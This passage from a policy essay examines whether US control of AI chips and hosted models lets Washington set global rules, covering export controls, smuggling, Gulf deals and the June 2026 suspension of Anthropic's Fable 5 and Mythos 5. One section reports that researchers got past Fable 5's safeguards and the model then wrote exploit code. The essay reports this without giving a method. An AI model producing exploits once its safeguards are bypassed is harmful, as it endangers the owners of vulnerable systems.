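Bjørkholt also found that committees produced standards faster when more members were military allies, and more slowly when members imposed high tariffs on each other. Committees with more strategic rivals were also slower, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Rivals can evidently delay a standard they dislike, so as China becomes more active, some committees may produce fewer standards rather than Chinese ones.

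Galante and Feldman also see a direct security threat, arguing that with enough influence over internet routing standards, China could isolate Taiwan without cutting its cables. They confuse writing a standard with controlling the equipment that uses it. The Americans who wrote TCP/IP could not switch off anyone's network, and neither could whoever writes a routing standard, unless they had hidden a flaw in a text that every rival's engineers can read.

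Galante and Feldman's commercial argument is stronger. They expect countries that adopt Chinese standards to buy more Chinese equipment, just as countries that adopted GSM bought more from European manufacturers. China has signed more than 100 bilateral agreements on standards, mostly with developing countries, and these may matter more than its posts in Geneva because they do not need its rivals' consent. But Galante and Feldman count the agreements, not the standards that partner countries went on to adopt.

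## AI computing power and the rules attached to it, 2022 to 2026

American companies own most of the world's compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, whereas no country owns most of the world's mobile networks. The American share of compute is larger than the share of submarine cable that British firms held in 1908, and it has been growing. Since October 2022 the US government has used this position mostly to decide who may have the best chips. It has also tried several times to attach rules to the chips, and these attempts are a more direct test of the White House claim than any older network.

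### Who designs, owns and houses the chips

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records. It counts compute in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that real performance can differ from these ratings, and most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two.

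Voronoi's *Ranked* uses this unit to compare what the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The four American designers together shipped about 97 percent. Nvidia's share is well below the 85 percent that Fishman gives, probably because his figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make mainly for their own data centres.

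Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that those companies rent abroad.

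Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) reported from Taipei, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China.

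These shares depend on continued spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of US GDP. It considers the American lead fragile because limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

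### What the United States does not own

American companies design the chips but mostly do not make them. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch can track them through customs records. Nvidia depends on TSMC of Taiwan for manufacturing and on SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea for memory. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Britain relied less on foreign suppliers in the 1870s, when factories on the Thames made the telegraph cable and the gutta-percha for its insulation came from within Britain's imperial reach.

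Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended these rules to more chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own export controls. American officials evidently preferred cooperation with the Netherlands, where ASML is based, to a legal fight.

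Enforcement in Taiwan also depends on the Taiwanese government, which in June 2026 was still considering whether to make it a crime to export AI chips to any buyer in China, not only to blacklisted firms (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*).

Alex Capri, a former executive who teaches in Singapore, doubts that any of this threatens American control. In *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure* (2026), he argues that Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to use their position as a weapon because they want to keep their earnings. That seems right for now, and it fits Fishman's definition, in which a coalition of close allies can hold a chokepoint together. But the members of a coalition have to agree before they can close a chokepoint. Capri takes that agreement for granted in his main claim, that the United States will stay dominant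 as long as it controls the infrastructure.

### What the buyers had to accept

Between 2022 and 2026 the US government issued or sponsored eight measures relevant to this question. The measures differ considerably in what the government asked of people outside the United States.

| Measure | What others had to accept | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese buyers were refused; other governments had to allow American checks on how buyers used the goods | Denial |
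| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Data centres around the world would have met baseline security duties | A security standard, never enforced |
| Rules for chip factories, January 2025 | Foreign factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted | A binding test, still in force |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Buyers choose American packages | No set rule; possible de facto standards |
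| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Partners cooperate on supply chains | Political commitment |
| Sales of H200 chips to China, January 2026 | Buyers show security procedures; chips go through testing in the United States | Security condition |
| Gulf chip deals, 2025 and 2026 | Controls on access, checks on customers, American monitoring | Security conditions in individual deals |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Security condition |

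The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* notes that the United States might also tighten restrictions on companies elsewhere if their governments prevented American officials from checking how they used the goods. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later. Neither version required China to adopt any standards or policies, and a Chinese laboratory that wrote its safety policy exactly as Washington wished would have got no more chips.

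#### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration came closest to using chips to spread a standard in its last week in office. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers. A small group of close allies could buy freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy nothing, and most of the world had quotas. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to give large clusters of chips, and the most advanced American models, to buyers and countries willing to accept safety and security measures.

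A company could get a special authorisation for its data centres if it met baseline security obligations, which were to apply from January 2026. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) adds that the rule also put the weights of closed models under export control for the first time. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy can run it.)

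These obligations would have been a standard in the full sense, a single specification by which officials could judge a data centre in India, Poland or Brazil. Many of the operators would not have chosen it, so its adoption would have been good evidence of American standard-setting power. But in May 2025, the month when most of the duties were to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

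A new administration might have dropped its predecessor's rule even without the protests, but they are still informative. The buyers had a poor outside option in January 2025, because nobody else could sell them comparable chips in quantity. They won anyway, with Nvidia and other sellers on their side. Similarly, at the London telegraph conference of 1879, Patey wanted cheaper cable rates, and the British cable companies talked their own government out of it. Control of a network is often split among parties with different aims, and those with something to sell dislike rules that reduce the number of customers.

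#### The test for chip factories

Foreigners do follow an American rule that attracted less attention. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set procedures for factories that make chips for other companies and for firms that package them. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. It can overcome the presumption in a few defined ways, which depend partly on whether the United States has approved the chip's designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed those ways further.

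A Taiwanese factory therefore classifies its customers' chips by an American test that it would hardly have invented itself. This is standard-setting power, and it has lasted nearly two years. But it covers one step in one supply chain, and its purpose is to keep chips out of China. Nobody has built a product around the test or would miss it if it disappeared, so the test will probably last only as long as Washington can punish those who ignore it.

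#### Exports, Pax Silica and the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred selling AI computing power abroad to rationing it. The American AI Exports Program relies on persuasion to spread standards, since a buyer can take the hardware and ignore American advice on regulation. Washington named the first consortia only in November 2026, so it is too early to know which standards foreign governments will adopt. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* that the United States should export its compute, but not to China. This view has the most support in Washington at present.

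The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership with countries including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, covering the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Its founding declaration is a statement of intent that sets a common aim but no particular specification. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the partnership, discussed how the United States can keep its lead. The partnership may matter a good deal for enforcement, since it includes several of the governments whose companies make the parts.

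The Gulf deals show what the United States can get when a buyer badly wants chips. Qatar accepted access controls and customer checks for buildings on its own soil, which are serious concessions for a government. These measures protect the chips but leave Qatar free to decide how AI may be used in its schools, courts and hospitals.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the product, that production for China will not use factory capacity they need, and that the recipient has sufficient security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips to verify their performance. Only the condition on security procedures requires the Chinese buyer to change what it does. The other three protect American supply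 or check that the chip is no faster than the limit.

### Megaspeed and the rule on rented chips

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Its assets grew about ninety-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It is suspected of buying Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and passing them on to Chinese companies. Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025. According to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026), Singapore's authorities say that servers with advanced chips left for Malaysia and may have gone elsewhere, contrary to exporters' declarations. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and the claims lack verifiable evidence.

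The case became a scandal in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Megaspeed's former chief executive and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November and was back in his post by 4 December. On 16 November BIS filed a rule on remote access and, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The rule closes a gap that four years of controls had left open. American law had restricted shipping chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet. Now anyone who supplies the chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

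"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is small by current standards, since Google alone has the equivalent of five million. The rule adds up data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by using several sites. It also covers an operator who bought the chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese one.

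BIS also imposed licence requirements on chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips that a foreign company already has, so the rule is meant to work by threatening to deny the company the next generation.

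This rule is demanding for a data centre operator in Johor because it determines which customers the company may serve. But it does not specify how to run the data centre, test a model or protect users, so it creates no standard that other countries might keep using on its merits.

Washington also has a less visible power over the operators. The CLOUD Act requires cloud companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, once American authorities have gone through legal procedures. Capri points out that for AI this can include users' prompts, the models' replies and records of who used a system and when. Farrell and Newman would call this a panopticon effect. It probably gives the United States more information about foreigners than Britain ever got from reading their telegrams.

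### Is compute a chokepoint?

Fishman's conditions are a dominant share, no quick substitute and little harm to the holder. Whether American companies meet the first condition depends on what the buyer needs. For the chips themselves, American designers exceed his benchmark of around 90 percent. Ownership of the chips is less concentrated. The five largest American owners hold 71 percent, and other American companies such as xAI and CoreWeave own part of the rest, so the total American share is higher but may still fall short of the benchmark.

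The evidence that American chips have few substitutes is mostly strong. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Cottier (2026) calculates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export, so a third country that falls out with Washington has no other large supplier. Bresnick (2026) makes this point in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, but also warns that American chips abroad help Chinese models to spread.

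But a buyer who cannot find a substitute chip may find another way to get the original. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's compute. The range is very wide. It helps that other methods give consistent answers:

- Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.
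- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If that covers whole data centres, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, it would be roughly a million H100s.
- Epoch's own figures nearly add up. If Google's five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's stock, the total is about 20 million, and the 5 percent that Chinese companies own is about a million. Adding 660,000 brings China to around 8 percent, not far from the 10 percent that Epoch gets from customs data.

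Smuggling weakens the American power to deny China AI chips, but the smuggled chips are American, so the engineers who use them keep writing software for American hardware. The same is true of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Strict controls that worked would push these engineers towards Huawei's system more than leaky ones have. Tighter controls have already had some of this effect. After they interrupted Nvidia's legal sales in China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute there, at least by the chips' rated speed.

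The American position is weakest on the condition about harm to the holder. China was a very large market for Nvidia, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang spent years cultivating Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling there. A company of Nvidia's size could bear the lost sales, but China's ability to retaliate is a much more serious threat.

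### Rare earths as a reply

In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs with strict export controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. Within weeks Ford had temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. The Trump administration agreed to reduce tariffs in exchange for China suspending the controls.

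The second round concerned chips more directly. That autumn the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Beijing then announced a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths, which closely resembles the American rules on foreign-made chips. Washington backed down, and BIS (2025) suspended the ownership rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended. The administration also began to loosen the controls on Nvidia's chips, according to Fishman, and the H200 rule followed in January.

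In this case, China got the United States to change its rules by threatening to withhold an input that had no quick substitute. China did not need a large share of AI infrastructure to do this, and it gave up very little by making the threat.

The economist Adam Posen argued in 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer any economic weapon the United States picks with a stronger one. Fishman replies that advanced chips, jet engines and the dollar are much harder to replace than rare earths, which other countries have the technology to refine, though the process is dirty and expensive. He cites ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that nearly collapsed within weeks when the United States cut off its supplies in 2018. It survived because Xi Jinping asked Trump for a reprieve. Fishman thinks Washington has the weapons but lacks the willingness to bear economic pain.

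Both views can be right about different periods. China's hold on rare earths could end within a decade if other countries pay for mines and refineries. Until then, it limits how hard the United States can press, and most American attempts to set rules for AI will fall within that time.

### Whether using a chokepoint wears it out

Fishman describes a feedback loop in which each time Washington closes a chokepoint, the target and many onlookers take steps to need it less. Each closure weakens American leverage only slightly, but the losses add up. He also criticises tightening restrictions gradually, because the target starts adapting at the first step and later steps have less effect. American chip policy since 2022 fits this description rather well, with new restrictions in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 and a loosening in between.

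Farrell and Newman revisited their theory in a 2025 essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*. They argued that other governments had learned from American methods, and that China had built its own export control system and could now do to the United States what the United States had done to others. They also worried that the Trump administration was weakening the agencies and alliances that such measures depend on. They differ slightly from Fishman in arguing that a chokepoint can keep its full force while its owner becomes worse off, because rivals have acquired chokepoints too.

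The history of the cables supports the loop, but slowly: fourteen years after the Boer War censorship, Britain's rivals still could not replace its network. Only four years have passed since the first chip controls. On the evidence so far:

- China's own chips are a growing part of China's supply but a shrinking part of the world's, because Nvidia and Google are expanding faster.
- Europe's sovereign clouds give its governments some protection if an American cloud company cuts them off. They give much less against a cut in chip supplies, since the chips in a European cloud are almost certainly American designs.
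- Gulf governments have responded to the controls by accepting conditions and buying more American chips.

No third country could use any of these as an alternative. But as the bargaining example suggested, an improving alternative would not change the buyers' behaviour until it was good enough to use.

Fishman also offers evidence that using a chokepoint does not always weaken it. After the main Western economies jointly froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose for three years, while the shares of other Western currencies fell. Anyone frightened by the freeze had little reason to move to euros or yen, because the governments behind those currencies had taken part too. He concludes that the United States should act with its allies, and that Congress should put some sectors off limits to the president. If he is right, the chip controls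 should erode more slowly than purely American sanctions would, because they already depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

### Why compute may not go the way of cables

Britain lost its cable business to shortwave radio, and it is tempting to expect something similar for AI chips. Three differences count against this.

Cables lasted for decades, whereas chips go out of date in a few years. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips will be about 9 percent of the stock in two years. A country with 10 percent of the world's compute that could neither buy nor make any more would then have less than 1 percent. The newest systems are also better than their ratings suggest at running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Li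 found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A chip seller can therefore renew its conditions with each new purchase, which the Eastern Telegraph Company could not do to a customer with a working cable.

The supply chain is also exceptionally hard to copy. France and Germany could lay cables once they had the money and the ships. China has spent heavily for years and has a huge electronics industry, but still makes only a few percent of what Nvidia does. Epoch estimates that China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a break in semiconductor supplies, such as one caused by a crisis over Taiwan.

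AI may already speed up AI research, which would be its most important difference from the telegraph, since telegrams did not by themselves help engineers invent better cables. If a lead in compute produces better models, and those models then design still better ones, a lead of a year or two could become too large for anyone to close. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts this process, called recursive self-improvement, at the center of the current debate over American technology controls. On that view, what the United States denies China in the next few years matters more than how the denial affects American influence later.

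Fast chip replacement helps the seller only while it has the best product. Standards last when the installed base is hard to move, but when buyers replace almost all their chips within two or three years, a rival who caught up could take most of the market in that time. The software written for the chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA, is more likely to keep buyers from switching.

The difficulty of copying the supply chain may not matter either. Shortwave radio made the British cable system unprofitable without anyone having to copy it, and did the same to the big French and American radio stations. The counterpart in AI would be a method that gets similar results from far less compute or from much simpler chips. There is no sign that such a method has made the large data centres redundant, and companies are still ordering more. But radio engineers were also building bigger stations in 1923, before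 shortwave made them unprofitable.

The argument from self-improvement is the hardest to answer from history, because none of the older networks helped design its successor. It also fits the bargaining example. A country whose AI improved much faster than everyone else's would have a strong outside option, while the others would do badly without its models, so it could set the terms. But the gains would have to stay in that country, even though researchers change jobs, companies publish results and copies of models get out. The country would also have to want others to follow its rules more than it wanted to keep its best systems from them. With chips, the American government has so far put more effort into restricting access than into getting other countries to follow its rules.

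## Access to AI models and their weights, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to stop foreigners from using an AI model. It had already restricted the chips that train and run models, but a foreign bank or hospital that wanted to use an American model could usually open an account. How far this power reaches depends on how a developer supplies its model.

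### Hosted access and released weights

With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. Customers send prompts over the internet and get answers back, but they have no copy of the model to run if they lose access. Anthropic supplies its Claude models this way, as does OpenAI with its leading GPT models. The developer can change the model, refuse a customer or switch the service off, and its home government may be able to order it to do so.

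The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A user with enough chips can then run the model privately, adjust it with further training and pass on copies. The developer can set licence terms and stop publishing new versions, but it can't recall copies or see what people ask them. It therefore gives up both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe, monitoring users and cutting off their access.

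Many people use open-weight models through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own or rented chips and charges for the answers. A provider can drop a customer, but the customer can use the same model through another provider. Keeping a closed model in a local data centre gives less protection against losing access. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, argued in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting data and computing on French soil would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

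Rivals can copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing this, and the French AI and Digital Council thinks distillation almost certainly explains much of how Chinese laboratories caught up.

### The weights rule of January 2025

The diffusion rule would have required companies to get permission before sending the weights of advanced closed models to data centres in countries outside a favoured group. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, so this control was never really tested.

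The rule would not have stopped foreigners from using American models. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them mainly affects foreign employees who work with them directly, not ordinary users. Open-weight models fell outside the rule, and export law in general exempts software that is already widely available.

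When officials became alarmed about a particular model in 2026, they had no list entry for it and no rule on remote use, so they wrote the company a letter.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. One week earlier, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order said it created no licensing requirement.

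Within days, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

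On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it needed a licence to supply either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports Lutnick's stated reason, which was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

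Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

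Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

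It is hard to say how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode* (2026), cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, for much the same reason. If they were right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get by downloading a Chinese model.

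The order changed how Anthropic operates. In consultation with American officials, the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The filter also applies to people who use Fable 5 outside the United States, such as programmers in France. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. It also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for how serious a safeguard failure is.

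That is a kind of standard-setting power, since the programmer accepted a rule without any say in it. But the rule lasts only as long as the programmer stays with Fable 5. No foreign government changed a law or adopted an American test because of the shutdown, and the concessions to Washington came from Anthropic's managers.

### Is a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters before, including to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. They take effect at once and need no public consultation. They usually concern particular buyers, but Just Security, a legal journal, calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

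American law also treats some events inside the country as exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to Canada. People dispute whether someone who sends a prompt to a model has received a "release" of anything.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export, because users see its answers but never its weights or source code. The US Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Releasing source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but the definition leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source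 from it. Distillation looks similar, since it is also a laborious way to extract something the supplier did not provide.

The government has three possible replies:

- Dilyn Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the broad case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to govern.
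- Distillation might make access equivalent to release, because enough answers can transfer much of what a model knows.
- Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly does receive the answer.

The last argument is the strongest, but it would justify only blocking dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including uses such as help with spreadsheets. To justify restricting the whole model, he would have had to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

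Congress has given some reason to doubt the department's reading. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Members would have had little reason to pass it if the law already covered such use. In June four members from both parties asked Lutnick for his legal authority and evidence, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

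No court has ruled on this question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The power therefore remains available, at least as a threat. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

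The November 2026 rule on renting chips remotely controls the supply of computing power to Chinese companies. It does not address whether a prompt sent from Toronto is an export, so that question remains unsettled.

### What foreign governments said and did

European politicians on the right and left reacted similarly within hours. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, called France a digital colony of the United States. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate and repeated its case for technological independence.

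Christakis thinks the Europeans misread the order. American law gave officials no quick way to stop Americans from using an American model, so they used export control, which works by nationality. By most accounts they had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everybody. He compares the order with the American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which restricted foreign sales but not domestic use. He seems right that the US government was not targeting Europe. But the practical lesson for a French hospital is nearly the same, because it can lose access just as completely without being a target.

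There is much less evidence of anyone leaving American models than the reaction suggests. The largest European plan, a package for chips, cloud services and AI, came out on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The Commission estimated the investment needed at about €422 billion over ten years, but had not settled who would pay. Its proposed law would reserve only about a tenth of public cloud contracts for suppliers that meet a strong European standard. The European Parliament had replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and several governments had removed Microsoft products from some public offices. These switches happened before the shutdown and did not involve AI models.

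A week after the letter, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. This may be the most significant change, but agencies rarely choose a supplier in a week, so they probably began deciding before the letter. The French AI and Digital Council asked for preference for European suppliers in public purchasing, more computing power and European frontier models, all of which governments would still have to pay for.

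Some researchers wanted heavy joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University preferred smaller, more efficient models and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. France's Mistral, the strongest European developer, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors. That is far less than the €422 billion plan, but the money would go directly to a company that already makes models.

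Customers' behaviour is harder to track because few companies announce which model they use. *License to model* (2026), a client note from the law firm HSF Kramer, advised businesses to check their contracts and make contingency plans. Legion's lawsuit shows that at least one customer wanted its American model back. The shutdown lasted under three weeks, which was probably too short to make many large users switch, especially since Anthropic's older models still worked. It may have persuaded some to keep a second supplier ready, which would not show up in a count of lost customers.

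A foreign company can replace an AI model much sooner than France and Germany could replace the British cables, partly because Chinese developers give their models away.

### Chinese models on American chips

The best open-weight models come from China and lag the leading American models by some months. Companies outside China can run them without the developer's help, and many do. In November 2026 the researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick found at least 16 inference providers headquartered outside China offering DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its Bedrock service. The American companies Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes resources to help companies run them on its chips.

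Chinese models used abroad mostly can't run on Chinese hardware, because China has no advanced chips to spare. Each new American-equipped data centre in Latin America, the Gulf or Southeast Asia therefore gives Chinese models another place to run. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick see this as a contradiction in the Trump administration's policy, which aims for American leadership in both chips and models.

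The count of sixteen providers selling DeepSeek's model does not measure how much people use it. The providers could have millions of customers between them or only a few thousand, and few of those customers may choose this model. Download totals are also a poor measure, because a company can download the model once and serve a whole country, while a hobbyist may download it ten times. But the count does show that a customer who loses one provider has many others, most of them probably outside Beijing's control.

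Developers can still earn money from models whose weights they release for free. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to negotiate terms with it once they pass $20 million in annual sales. Qualcomm similarly earned royalties on mobile networks that others built, but it could sue in the courts of every large market. It is unclear how well a Chinese company could enforce a licence like Moonshot's against a provider in, say, Brazil.

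China gains users and some goodwill from its open-weight models, but it cannot cut those users off. The American government was in the same position with TCP/IP. An open-weight model may reflect its maker's preferences, for example in the topics it is trained to avoid, and these can become the norm if enough people build on it. Users who object can retrain the model, though, which customers of Fable 5 cannot do.

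The November rule on remote access does not stop this trade. It applies based on who is renting the chips, and an American provider that runs DeepSeek's model for its own customers is not a Chinese company.

### What it costs to leave

A customer's dependence on a supplier can be judged by how quickly it could manage without that supplier. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how each product works. A hospital with strict approval rules would take longer than a small software company.

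| | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model | American AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops on the day of a cut-off | All use of the model | Nothing, for a user with a copy | New deliveries; installed chips keep working |
| Nearest substitute | Another hosted model, or an open-weight one | The same file from another provider | No other supplier of comparable size |
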